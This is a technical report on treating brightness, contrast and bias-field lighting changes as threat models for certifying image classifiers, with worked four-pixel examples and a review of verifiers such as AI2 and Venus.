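# Brightness and illumination changes as a threat model for image classifiers

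## Image classifiers, pixel attacks and what a certificate proves

An illumination threat model requires an image classifier to give a picture the same label when the lighting in it changes within stated limits. The change may be a uniform brightening, a loss of contrast, or a smooth gradient of light across the frame. Most of the definitions, algorithms and benchmark figures in robustness research come from work on a different kind of change, in which an attacker alters each pixel separately by a tiny amount. Lighting changes fit the same definitions but produce a very different set of pictures.

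An image classifier receives a picture as a vector x of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so n = 3,072. The classifier is a function f that computes one score per class from x and outputs the class with the highest score. In this literature f is nearly always a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. This function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and keeps positive ones unchanged.

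The gap between the top two scores is the margin. For a picture whose correct class is y, it is

m(x) = f_y(x) − (the largest score among the other classes).

A positive margin means the label is correct, and a change to the picture flips the label if it pushes the margin below zero.

### Threat models and certificates

In computer security, a threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every proposed defence to state one, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the defence's claims. A proof about a classifier needs only the capabilities, so the threat model becomes a set S(x) of altered versions of a picture x. The classifier must give every picture in S(x) the same label as x. For L-infinity noise of radius ε, S(x) contains every picture in which each pixel value differs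 from the original by at most ε. The values can change independently, so the set is a box with one dimension per pixel value. Researchers usually give ε in steps of 1/255, because ordinary image files store 256 levels per value.

A certificate is a proof that the margin m(x′) is positive for every x′ in S(x). It holds for one network, one image and one set. Some methods, such as randomized smoothing, provide certificates only with a stated statistical confidence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists.

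A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a certificate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images with ε = 2/255. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under a strong battery of attacks. A leading verifier with a 1,000-second limit could not certify any of the first ten images, though the network may well be robust on many of them.

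### Why pixel noise became the standard

The case for L-infinity noise began with the precision of image files. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. They then showed why classifiers react anyway. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_i, an attacker can raise it by ε times the sum of |w_i| by adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each pixel with a negative weight. That sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. With 3,072 values, an average weight of size 0.1 and ε = 2/255, the score moves by about 2.4, although no single pixel has changed visibly. A uniform brightness shift β moves the same score by β times the sum of the w_i, in which positive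 and negative weights cancel.

For a real network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) in place of the weights, and the attack needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25, it made a simple handwritten-digit classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a general training method that minimises the average, over pictures, of the worst loss anywhere in S(x). They searched for the worst case by taking repeated small gradient steps and moving the picture back into S(x) after each one. When S(x) is a box, moving the picture back only requires clipping each pixel to its own interval. That convenience probably did as much to make the L-infinity set popular as any argument about perception. Mądry and colleagues called the set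 a "natural notion" of an attack and, in the same passage, named richer measures of visual similarity as a direction for future research.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty defence papers that give the attacker a random picture and allow a change of bounded size, measured by L-infinity or a related norm. They could not find a compelling real system whose attacker needs the change to be invisible. They also objected that these norms are a poor measure of human perception. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in every one of these norms. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives examples of changes with equal L-infinity size, some of which preserve what a picture shows while others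 destroy it. Any bound ε large enough to allow all the harmless changes therefore also allows some that change the picture's true label.

Lighting changes are an obvious example of such harmless variation. Adding 0.1 to every pixel looks like a modest brightening to a person, but the resulting image lies far outside the box of radius 8/255 (about 0.031), which is already a large radius for certification on colour photographs.

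A classifier can fail under these norm-based threat models and still keep its label under every brightness shift of size at most ε. Those shifts form a single line segment inside the box of allowed perturbations, and the classifier may fail only at corners off that segment. Carlini and colleagues grant that the threat models are "highly limited" but defend them as a useful exercise, arguing that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. That argument does not hold for lighting, but a certificate for the box does cover every brightness shift up to ε.

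### How light enters a pixel value

The light that a surface sends towards a camera is the illumination falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the fraction of light that it returns. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of methods for removing fog and haze from pictures, writes this as R = Lρ. If a lamp dims to half its power, the light from a black coat and a white shirt both halve, and their ratio stays the same. Camera settings also scale the recorded value. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which models the camera in a laboratory optical device, combines aperture, shutter speed and sensor gain into one positive exposure factor. The model caps the result at 1 because a saturated sensor records nothing above its maximum, so two surfaces of different brightness get the same pixel value once both exceed that limit.

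Other contributions add to the signal. The sensor model in *Efficient HDR Reconstruction from Real-World Raw Images* (2023) contains an offset voltage, which keeps the output from falling below zero. Haze weakens the light from the scene and adds light of its own, more of it the farther away the object is. Bright sources scatter light between the elements of a lens, and the resulting veil, as *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes, can reduce contrast drastically. Glossy highlights do not fit the product either, so *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) gives them a separate additive term. Put together, and before any processing in the camera,

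pixel = k × illumination × reflectance + offset, cut off at 1,

where k stands for the exposure. A change in k or in the overall illumination acts as one contrast factor, and a change in the offset acts as one brightness shift. Where the illumination or the haze varies across the frame, the factor and the shift vary with it, and if they vary smoothly the result is a bias field.

Stored pictures are not proportional to light, however. Cameras apply a power law before saving, typically with exponent 1/2.2, which spends more of the 256 levels on dark tones, where human eyes are more sensitive. *BurstGP* (2026) spells out such a pipeline: channel gains, clipping to [0, 1], colour correction, the power law, and a final tone curve. Scaling survives the power law, because

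(kI)^(1/2.2) = k^(1/2.2) · I^(1/2.2).

Doubling the light multiplies every unsaturated stored value by 2^(1/2.2), about 1.37, so a multiplicative model is as good for stored pictures as for raw ones, with a different factor. (The common sRGB standard departs slightly from a pure power law, most visibly near black, and a tone curve bends the relation further.)

Adding a constant to the light, however, does not add a constant to the stored pixel values. If haze adds 0.05 to the light everywhere, a dark pixel with I = 0.05 rises from 0.256 to 0.351 in the stored file, while a brighter one with I = 0.5 rises only from 0.730 to 0.762. Adding one number to every stored pixel therefore only approximates haze or stray light, and a certificate computed for that model has the same limitation.

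### An attacker's light and ordinary light

Some attackers choose the lighting. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, describe pirates who re-film a television screen so that copyright filters miss a broadcast, and whose viewers do not mind that the picture looks different. In most applications, though, brightness depends on weather, lamps and camera settings, and nobody is trying to cause an error. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, follow a German industrial specification in distinguishing adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as variation in brightness. Researchers customarily verify networks against attacks, but for corruptions they mostly measure accuracy on a benchmark of altered pictures.

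Worst-case analysis is also useful for unintended changes, because random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A search for the worst case can find it, and a certificate proves that no such failure exists within the permitted range. The certificate is the same mathematical statement whether an attacker or the weather changes the light, but engineers justify the limits of the range by what an attacker's equipment could do in the first case and by the conditions the camera will meet in the second. The worst case can be too strict a standard for natural light, since a single failure at a very improbable setting is enough to prevent certification. A certificate also doesn't show how often the light will leave the permitted range.

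### Four ways to bound the margin

Certifying a picture means finding the smallest margin over S(x), or at least a number that the margin cannot fall below. A toy network shows how the main methods go about it. The picture has one pixel, x = 0.5, which may move by 0.1 either way (with a single pixel, L-infinity noise and a brightness shift coincide). Two neurons take the pixel as input,

a = ReLU(10x − 5) and b = ReLU(10x − 4.5),

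and the margin is m = 0.2 + b − a. At x = 0.5 this gives a = 0, b = 0.5 and m = 0.7. A certificate has to show that m stays positive for all x from 0.4 to 0.6.

**Exact solvers** treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, off (output 0) and on (output equal to input). A mixed-integer program encodes this choice as a 0-or-1 variable and minimises m under linear constraints. An SMT solver, a logic engine that also handles arithmetic, keeps the choice as an either/or condition and looks for an x with m ≤ 0. Here both neurons are off up to x = 0.45, where m = 0.2. Between 0.45 and 0.5 only b is on, and m rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Above 0.5 both are on and m stays at 0.7. No x turns a on and b off. The minimum is 0.2, which is above 0, so the label is safe. Larger networks are harder because k undecided neurons can have up to 2^k combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, and Kaulen,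 Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard instances often cannot be solved within reasonable computing budgets.

**Interval bound propagation** (IBP) computes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. The input of a runs from −1 to 1, so a lies in [0, 1]. The input of b runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so b lies in [0, 1.5]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so IBP returns no certificate. This margin requires both b = 0, which needs x ≤ 0.45, and a = 1, which needs x = 0.6. No picture can meet both conditions, but the intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same pixel. A negative bound is therefore not a counterexample. IBP is very fast, though, and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

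**Symbolic bounds** keep part of that dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input. Over the permitted range, a is at most 5x − 2, the line joining the ends of its graph, and b is at least 10x − 4.5. Substituting both gives m ≥ 5x − 2.3, which is −0.3 at worst. Other lines also bound b from below, and the best one here, 5x − 2.25, cancels x and gives m ≥ −0.05. This is much better than −0.8 but still not a proof, because a straight line cannot match the kink in a ReLU.

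**Branch and bound** removes kinks one at a time. It computes a quick bound and, if that is inconclusive, splits the problem and bounds each part again. Splitting on neuron a gives two cases. For x ≤ 0.5, a is 0 and b is at least 0, so m ≥ 0.2. For x ≥ 0.5, both neurons are on, with a = 10x − 5 and b = 10x − 4.5, so m = 0.7. The margin is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof. In general, the procedure stops with a certificate once every part has a positive lower bound, or with a counterexample as soon as it finds an actual input whose margin is negative.

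Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier exact methods, including SMT solvers, are special cases of branch and bound. According to *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, the top tools in recent verification competitions, also use it. A verifier can split the range of the inputs instead of the neurons, as the early tool ReluVal did. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as inefficient when the input has many dimensions, but this objection is much weaker when the input is one or two lighting parameters instead of thousands of pixels.

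Training a network so that it can be certified against pixel noise still lowers its accuracy considerably. Developers include IBP bounds in the training loss so that a verifier can later find proofs. In 2026 Melis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, from a network that classifies 79.21% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255 they reported 35.84% certified accuracy and 53.69% on unaltered images. SortNet, an older network with a specialised architecture in place of ReLUs, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at that radius. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at the larger radius has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for their reported results, and that tuning on separate images gives consistently worse results, so published figures of this kind are probably somewhat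 too high.

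## The set of images a lighting change produces, worked on four pixels

To define L-infinity noise of radius ε, one interval per pixel is enough. A lighting threat model has two parts: a parameter set, which contains the permitted values of a few numbers, and a rule that turns each choice of those numbers into a picture. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the rule as a function g(x, p), where x is the original picture and p lists the parameters. If P is the parameter set, the image set is

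S(x) = { g(x, p) : p in P }.

Mohapatra and colleagues measure the size of a change by its parameters, not by how much the pixel values change. Pixel noise is the special case with one parameter per pixel, g(x, p) = x + p. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, had already defined robustness in terms of parameters, requiring the network to give g(x, p) the same label as x for every p in P. They restrict P to a chosen range, since there is little point in requiring the right label at a setting that turns every pixel black.

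Even with only one or two parameters, testing many values does not replace a proof. The parameters are real numbers, so even a grid of a million values leaves gaps in which the label could change, as Mohapatra and colleagues point out. An exception is a stored 8-bit picture that shifts only by whole levels. The range from −0.1 to 0.1 then contains 51 shifts, and running the network on each of them shows whether the label changes. This shortcut is of limited use because real light changes before the camera rounds the pixel values.

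### Brightness and contrast

A brightness shift adds one number β to every pixel:

x_i′ = x_i + β.

For contrast, two definitions are in common use. Plain contrast multiplies every pixel by a factor c, and centred contrast multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed grey value μ:

x_i′ = c·x_i or x_i′ = μ + c(x_i − μ).

A factor c below 1 darkens the whole picture under the plain definition, but under the centred one it brightens pixels below μ and darkens pixels above it, moving both towards μ. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses centred contrast with |c − 1| ≤ γ and sets μ to a mean pixel value of 0.2585.

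Multiplying out the brackets shows how the definitions are related:

μ + c(x_i − μ) = c·x_i + (1 − c)μ.

Centred contrast is plain contrast plus a brightness shift that depends on c, so the same range of c can produce quite different sets of images under the two definitions. If the brightest pixel is 0.8 and c runs from 0.8 to 1.2, plain contrast changes that pixel by up to 0.16, while contrast centred on μ = 0.5 changes it by up to 0.06. Published contrast ranges are therefore comparable only if they use the same μ.

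Image software uses the terms "brightness" and "contrast" inconsistently. In *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the OpenCV image library, Huamán gives the formula αx + β, where α adjusts contrast and β adjusts brightness. Huamán also remarks that the contrast tool in the image editor GIMP seems to be centred. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, "brightness" is a multiplier, so *adjust_brightness* produces a black image at factor 0 and doubles the brightness at factor 2. This report calls that operation plain contrast. PyTorch's *adjust_contrast* is centred, since it produces solid grey at factor 0.

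### Bias fields

The term "bias field" comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where the same tissue can look brighter in one part of a scan than in another, often by 10 to 20%. The variation is smooth, so a low-order polynomial in position describes it well. TorchIO's *RandomBiasField* adds this artefact to medical scans, using polynomials of order 3 by default.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, apply the same model to uneven lighting in photographs. They take their definition from *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021). For a row of n pixels, a k-th order change multiplies the picture by one polynomial and adds another:

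x_i′ = x_i·(a₀ + a₁(i/n) + … + a_k(i/n)^k) + (d₀ + d₁(i/n) + … + d_k(i/n)^k).

With k = 0, only the contrast factor a₀ and the brightness shift d₀ remain. With k = 1, the light can also increase steadily from one end of the row to the other, as it does beside a window.

For a picture with H rows and W columns, each polynomial is a sum of terms a_tg·(i/H)^t·(j/W)^g, with t and g each running from 0 to k. A third-order multiplicative field (k = 3) therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 parameters. This count includes products such as i³j³, and limiting the total degree to 3 would reduce it to 10. Adding an additive field of the same order brings the total to 32 parameters, compared with one for a brightness shift and two for brightness with contrast.

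In their experiments, Henriksen and Lomuscio use only multiplicative fields. They let the constant coefficient vary within 1 ± δ and each of the other 15 within ± δ/15. At the corner of the picture where i = H and j = W, every term of the polynomial reaches its full size, so the factor can be anything from 1 − 2δ to 1 + 2δ. At the opposite corner of a 32-by-32 picture, the 15 position-dependent terms contribute almost nothing, and the factor stays within about 1 ± δ. With δ = 0.06, light may change by 12% in one corner but only by about 6% in the other. This difference comes from measuring position from a corner instead of the centre, not from the physics of lighting, which favours no corner. As a result, a picture and its mirror image have different image sets.

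### A segment, a patch and a slab

Before clipping, all these rules are linear in their parameters for a fixed picture, and this determines the shape of the image set. A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. Brightness shifts trace out the segment x + β·(1, …, 1), which is a main diagonal of the L-infinity box with the same radius. It runs from the corner where every pixel has fallen by the full amount to the corner where every pixel has risen by that amount.

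When plain contrast varies as well as brightness, the image changes by (c − 1)x + β·(1, …, 1). These changes have two directions, so the image set is a parallelogram, or a line segment if x is a uniform grey. For μ = 0.5, c within 1 ± 0.2 and β within ± 0.1, the images that centred contrast produces form one diagonal of this parallelogram. A third-order multiplicative field allows up to 16 directions, one for each term of the polynomial, so its image set is a flat region with up to 16 dimensions.

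These sets have zero volume in pixel space, so a picture drawn at random from a noise box around x has zero chance of being a pure lighting change of x. This depends on the lighting change having fewer parameters than the picture has pixel values. A third-order field on a row of four pixels has four coefficients, and if none of the pixels is black, suitable coefficients can turn the row into any other row. Real pictures have far more pixel values than the field has coefficients. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the report on a contest between verifiers, lists an effective input dimension of 16 for its bias-field benchmark on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3,100 for noise on colour pictures of that size. With only 16 parameters, the same field apparently acts on all three colour channels, so the set excludes changes in the tint of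 the light.

### Four pixels

Take a row of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and allow a contrast factor c from 0.8 to 1.2 together with a brightness shift β from −0.1 to 0.1. Pixel i moves by (c − 1)x_i + β, which is at most 0.2x_i + 0.1 in either direction. The last pixel is the brightest and moves farthest. At c = 0.8 and β = −0.1 the picture becomes

(0.06, 0.22, 0.38, 0.54),

and the last pixel has dropped by 0.26. The smallest L-infinity ball around x that contains the whole image set therefore has radius 0.26.

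That ball also contains many images that no lighting change can produce. The steps between neighbouring pixels in x are all equal, and they stay equal under any c and β. The picture (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) differs from x by 0.1 in a single pixel, well inside the ball, but its steps are unequal, so no choice of c and β produces it.

Now let a classifier have the margin w·x with weights w = (−1, 1, −1, 1), so that it compares the second and fourth pixels with the first and third. On the original picture the margin is −0.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4. The weights sum to zero, so a brightness shift cancels out, and a contrast factor multiplies the margin:

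w·(cx + β) = 0.4c.

Under the lighting change, the margin never falls below 0.32, so the label does not change. L-infinity noise of radius 0.26 can raise the first and third pixels by 0.26 and lower the other two by the same amount, giving (0.46, 0.14, 0.86, 0.54). The margin is then 0.4 − 4 × 0.26 = −0.64, so the label changes.

A ball is a loose container because it gives every pixel the radius that only the brightest one needs. A box with a separate radius for each pixel, here 0.14, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26, is tighter, but its worst margin is still negative, at 0.4 − 0.80 = −0.40. Mohapatra and colleagues tried both containers on real networks and could certify only very small lighting changes with them.

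For a field, multiply pixel i by a₀ + a₁·i/4, with a₀ from 0.9 to 1.1 and a₁ from −0.1 to 0.1. The margin becomes

a₀(w·x) + a₁·(−0.2·1 + 0.4·2 − 0.6·3 + 0.8·4)/4 = 0.4a₀ + 0.5a₁,

and its smallest value is 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.31. The last pixel again moves farthest, by 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.16. Noise of that radius would bring the margin down to −0.24.

| Change to the picture | Worst margin under this change | Radius of the enclosing ball | Worst margin in the ball | Worst margin in the tighter box |
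|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β within ± 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Contrast, c within 1 ± 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.32 | 0.26 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| First-order field | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.05 |

The tighter box is enough for a certificate only with the field. The field barely changes the pixels at the dark end of the row, so the box is much smaller than the ball there.

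### How much margin a linear classifier loses

The same calculation works for any linear margin m(x) = w·x + b, where b is a fixed offset. If we ignore clipping for now, changing the picture by d changes the margin by w·d, and the largest drop in the margin depends on which d the threat model permits.

Two of the losses follow from the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. For noise of radius ε, the loss is ε times the sum of the |w_i|, usually written ε‖w‖₁, and for a brightness shift of at most β, it is β|Σw_i|.

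For plain contrast, with c within 1 ± γ, the change is d = (c − 1)x and the worst loss is γ|w·x|. For centred contrast, the worst loss is γ|w·x − μΣw_i|. If brightness and plain contrast vary independently, their worst losses add. The same is true of the coefficients of a field, each of which contributes its permitted deviation times |Σ w_i·x_i·(i/n)^t|.

The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values, so the worst brightness shift never reduces the margin more than the worst noise of the same radius. The two reductions are equal when no two weights have opposite signs. For example, the classifier with w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = −1.8 thresholds the picture's total brightness. Its margin on x is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. Noise can reduce that margin by up to 4ε and a brightness shift by up to 4β, so either can reduce it to zero at a radius of 0.05. The most damaging noise lowers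 all four pixels equally, which is a brightness shift.

The effect of contrast on this classifier depends on how contrast is defined. Plain contrast lowers the margin by 2γ, so a factor of 0.9 brings it to zero. Contrast centred on μ = 0.5, the mean of the four pixels, leaves their sum unchanged and so has no effect on the margin. If the offset b were 0, as in the earlier example, plain contrast would multiply the whole margin by c, and no positive factor could flip the label.

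A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but as long as no ReLU switches on or off, its margin is a linear function of the image and the gradient takes the place of w. For small changes, the ratio |Σw_i| / ‖w‖₁ therefore compares the network's sensitivity to a brightness shift with its sensitivity to noise. The ratio is 0 for the classifier with alternating weights and 1 for the one that adds up the pixels. The geometry doesn't determine where a trained network falls between these values, so this has to be measured.

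### Clipping

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and lighting changes can push them out. In the four-pixel example, c = 1.2 and β = 0.1 would set the last pixel to 1.06. Clipping replaces each value by

min(max(x_i′, 0), 1).

Clipping the last pixel at 1 does not change the results here. It lowers the margin at that setting from 0.48 to 0.42, which is still above 0.32. The enclosing radius stays at 0.26 because darkening causes the largest movement.

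Larger changes lose information that no later change of brightness or contrast can restore. Huamán corrects an underexposed photograph with a gain of 1.3 and a shift of 40 on the 0-to-255 scale. Every value above about 165 becomes 255, so the clouds in the photograph lose their detail.

Clipping also bends the image set. As β grows from 0, all four pixels rise together until the last one reaches 1 at β = 0.2. It stays there while the other three keep rising. The third pixel reaches 1 at β = 0.4, the second at β = 0.6, and the first at β = 0.8, when the picture is completely white. The path is still one-dimensional, but it has a kink wherever a pixel reaches 1.

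The formula β|Σw_i| no longer holds on such a path. For w = (−1, 1, −1, 1) it gives a loss of zero at any shift, but the clipped picture's margin is 0.4 at β = 0.2, 0.3 at β = 0.3 and 0 at β = 0.8. The margin falls because the last pixel, once clipped at 1, no longer offsets the others.

A certificate for unclipped pictures therefore does not cover clipped ones. Suppose the classifier has an offset of −0.25. Without clipping, its margin is 0.15 for every β, but with clipping, the label flips soon after β = 0.35. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's constraints for brightness and contrast don't include clipping, so their image sets can include invalid pixel values. Mohapatra and colleagues build clipping into the rule, as do Henriksen and Lomuscio. Two ReLUs per pixel reproduce clipping exactly, so an ordinary network layer can carry it out.

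A bent set is also harder for verifiers that use symbolic bounds. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when such a verifier certifies a set of pictures in a single pass, it also certifies every mixture of them (the convex hull of the set). For a straight segment or a flat patch, this adds no pictures, because the mixtures already belong to the set. On the clipped path, averaging the pictures at β = 0 and β = 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9), which no brightness shift of x produces. The verifier has to prove the label for this picture too, and may fail because of it. Splitting the range of β at the kinks removes the problem. The problem is more serious for rotation, because mixtures of rotated pictures can look like a different class.

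### What a certificate for one set implies about another

A certificate covers every picture in its set, so it also covers every subset. Elboher and colleagues use this within each kind of change. If a network's label stays the same for all brightness shifts up to 0.3, it also stays the same for all shifts up to 0.2, and any counterexample found in the smaller range is also a counterexample for the larger one.

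By the same reasoning, a noise certificate of radius r covers every lighting change whose image set lies inside the ball of radius r. This includes brightness shifts up to r, plain contrast factors within 1 ± r/(the brightest pixel value), and Henriksen and Lomuscio's fields with any δ up to r/2. These bounds still hold with clipping, because the original pixels lie between 0 and 1, so cutting a value off at 0 or 1 never moves it farther from the original.

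If the picture contains a white pixel, a certificate at radius 8/255 covers contrast factors only from 0.969 to 1.031. A larger radius soon includes harmful changes too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio brightened a handwritten digit and, separately, added random noise to it. The brightened version lies at an L-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original. The noisy version is closer, at 16.02, although its correct label is much less clear.

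If a brightness shift of at most r flips a picture's label, the shifted picture is also a counterexample for noise of radius r. At equal radius, then, brightness can never defeat a classifier on more pictures than noise does. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* reports more counterexamples under brightness shifts than under noise, but it used brightness shifts of up to 5/255 or 10/255 and noise of only up to 1/255, 3/255 or 5/255. The comparison shows that a larger coherent change can produce more counterexamples than a smaller incoherent one, which is compatible with the containment argument.

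A lighting certificate gives no guarantee against noise, however small its radius. If the alternating weights of the four-pixel example are extended to a picture with 3,072 values, with half of the weights −1, half +1, and a margin of 0.4 again, brightness shifts don't change the margin until clipping begins. Noise can reduce it to zero at a radius of 0.4/3,072, or about 0.00013, a thirtieth of a single step in an 8-bit file.

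## Brightness and contrast as an added input layer: Venus and Semantify-NN

A verifier built for pixel noise takes as input a box of images, defined by a range of values for each pixel. To apply it to lighting changes, researchers can enclose all the altered images in such a box, or they can add a transform layer in front of the network so the verifier handles a few lighting parameters instead of thousands of pixels. The first method is simpler, and an early test of "brightening" used it.

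### Brightening as a box

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presents a verifier that passes a geometric shape containing all the permitted images through the network, layer by layer. In its brightening test with bound δ, each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value from its original value up to 1, and darker pixels stay fixed. For x = (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges from 0.85 to 1, and the third from 0.9 to 1.

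The bright pixels vary independently, so this set is a box inside the L-infinity ball of radius δ. For one handwritten 8 and δ = 0.085, 84 pixels can brighten, which gives more than 10^1154 images in 64-bit arithmetic. Nearly all of them have random speckles in the white strokes that no change in lighting would cause.

Gehr and colleagues took the idea from *DeepXplore* (2017), a testing tool that searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Its lighting rule is a true brightness shift because each step adds the same amount to every pixel or subtracts it from every pixel. The tool averages the gradient over all pixels and uses the sign of the average to choose between brightening and darkening. For a linear classifier, this average equals, up to a factor of n, the sum Σw_i that determines how much a brightness shift changes the output. With this rule,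 *DeepXplore* found at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, starting from 2,000 pictures each time.

The brightening box lets each pixel brighten independently, which Gehr and colleagues describe as a stronger property than the one in *DeepXplore*, but it does not include uniform shifts. Adding 0.05 to the three-pixel example gives (0.65, 0.90, 0.95), and the box does not allow the first pixel to change. A certificate for the box therefore covers no uniform shift of any picture that has a pixel darker than 1 − δ, and no darkening. The box suits cases where only part of the picture gets brighter because of shadows, which Gehr and colleagues also mention.

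Gehr and colleagues' verifier could have handled a uniform shift exactly. It mainly represents sets of images as zonotopes, each defined by a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables that run from −1 to 1. A uniform shift moves an image along a line segment, which is a zonotope with one such variable. Elsewhere in the same paper, they certify images along a line in the direction of a gradient attack.

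Shared variables also help inside the network, because they record which neurons' values change together. Gehr and colleagues tested 60 properties by combining ten pictures from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits (white on black, 28 by 28 pixels), with six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, plain intervals proved 11 properties and zonotopes proved 43. Reluplex, an exact solver, proved none when given an hour for each.

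### Venus: lighting as linear constraints

Kouvaros and Lomuscio argued that enclosing a transformation in a region of pictures yields violations at pictures the transformation cannot produce. (This is true of boxes, but a zonotope represents unclipped brightness and contrast changes exactly.) They call their own property local transformational robustness, where "local" means that it concerns a single picture. Their tool, Venus, treats the lighting change as a layer in front of the network and translates the whole problem into one mixed-integer program.

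The lighting layer needs very little. With permitted ranges for c and β, the program contains

c_min ≤ c ≤ c_max, β_min ≤ β ≤ β_max, x_i′ = c·x_i + β.

The picture is fixed, so each x_i is a known number and the last equation is linear in the two unknowns. If the picture can also vary, c·x_i is a product of two unknowns, which most verifiers cannot handle. Elboher and colleagues therefore add brightness to a network once, as a single extra input neuron, but build a separate network for each picture when they check contrast.

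Behind the lighting layer come the layers of the original network. For a ReLU with weighted sum z and output y, Venus adds a variable s that is either 0 or 1, together with a large constant M:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M·s, y ≤ M·(1 − s).

If s = 0, the second and third conditions force y = z, so the neuron is on. If s = 1, the first and last force y = 0, and z cannot be positive, so the neuron is off. The networks also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of neurons. Earlier encodings used one 0-or-1 variable for each neuron in the block. Kouvaros and Lomuscio number the neurons in binary and use one variable per digit, so a block of four neurons needs only two variables.

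A final group of constraints requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one, so a tie counts as a failure. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the network is robust for the picture and the parameter set if and only if the whole program has no solution. Any solution contains values of c and β at which a wrong class ties with or beats the correct one. Conversely, if some setting causes an error, running the network on that setting gives a value for every variable in the program, and those values solve it. The method is therefore complete, meaning that given enough time, it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

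Venus was tested on a convolutional MNIST network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy, using 100 correctly classified images and a time limit of 200 seconds per image. In four of the five lighting settings, it determined whether the network was robust for all 100 images, taking 1.1 to 10 seconds on average. In the widest setting, it did so for 97. Venus found the network robust for at most two images in any setting, and for none in the widest.

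It is unclear what this reveals about the network. The paper lists the smallest setting as [0.01, 0.03] × [0.99, 1.01] without stating which interval belongs to which parameter. The accompanying text introduces contrast before luminosity. If the intervals follow that order, c lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and β is close to 1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the picture is then almost uniformly white, and the digit differs from its background by at most 0.03. If they run from 0 to 255, which the paper does not rule out, the picture is almost black. A network that receives nearly the same blank picture every time will usually give the same label, so very few digits would keep their own label.

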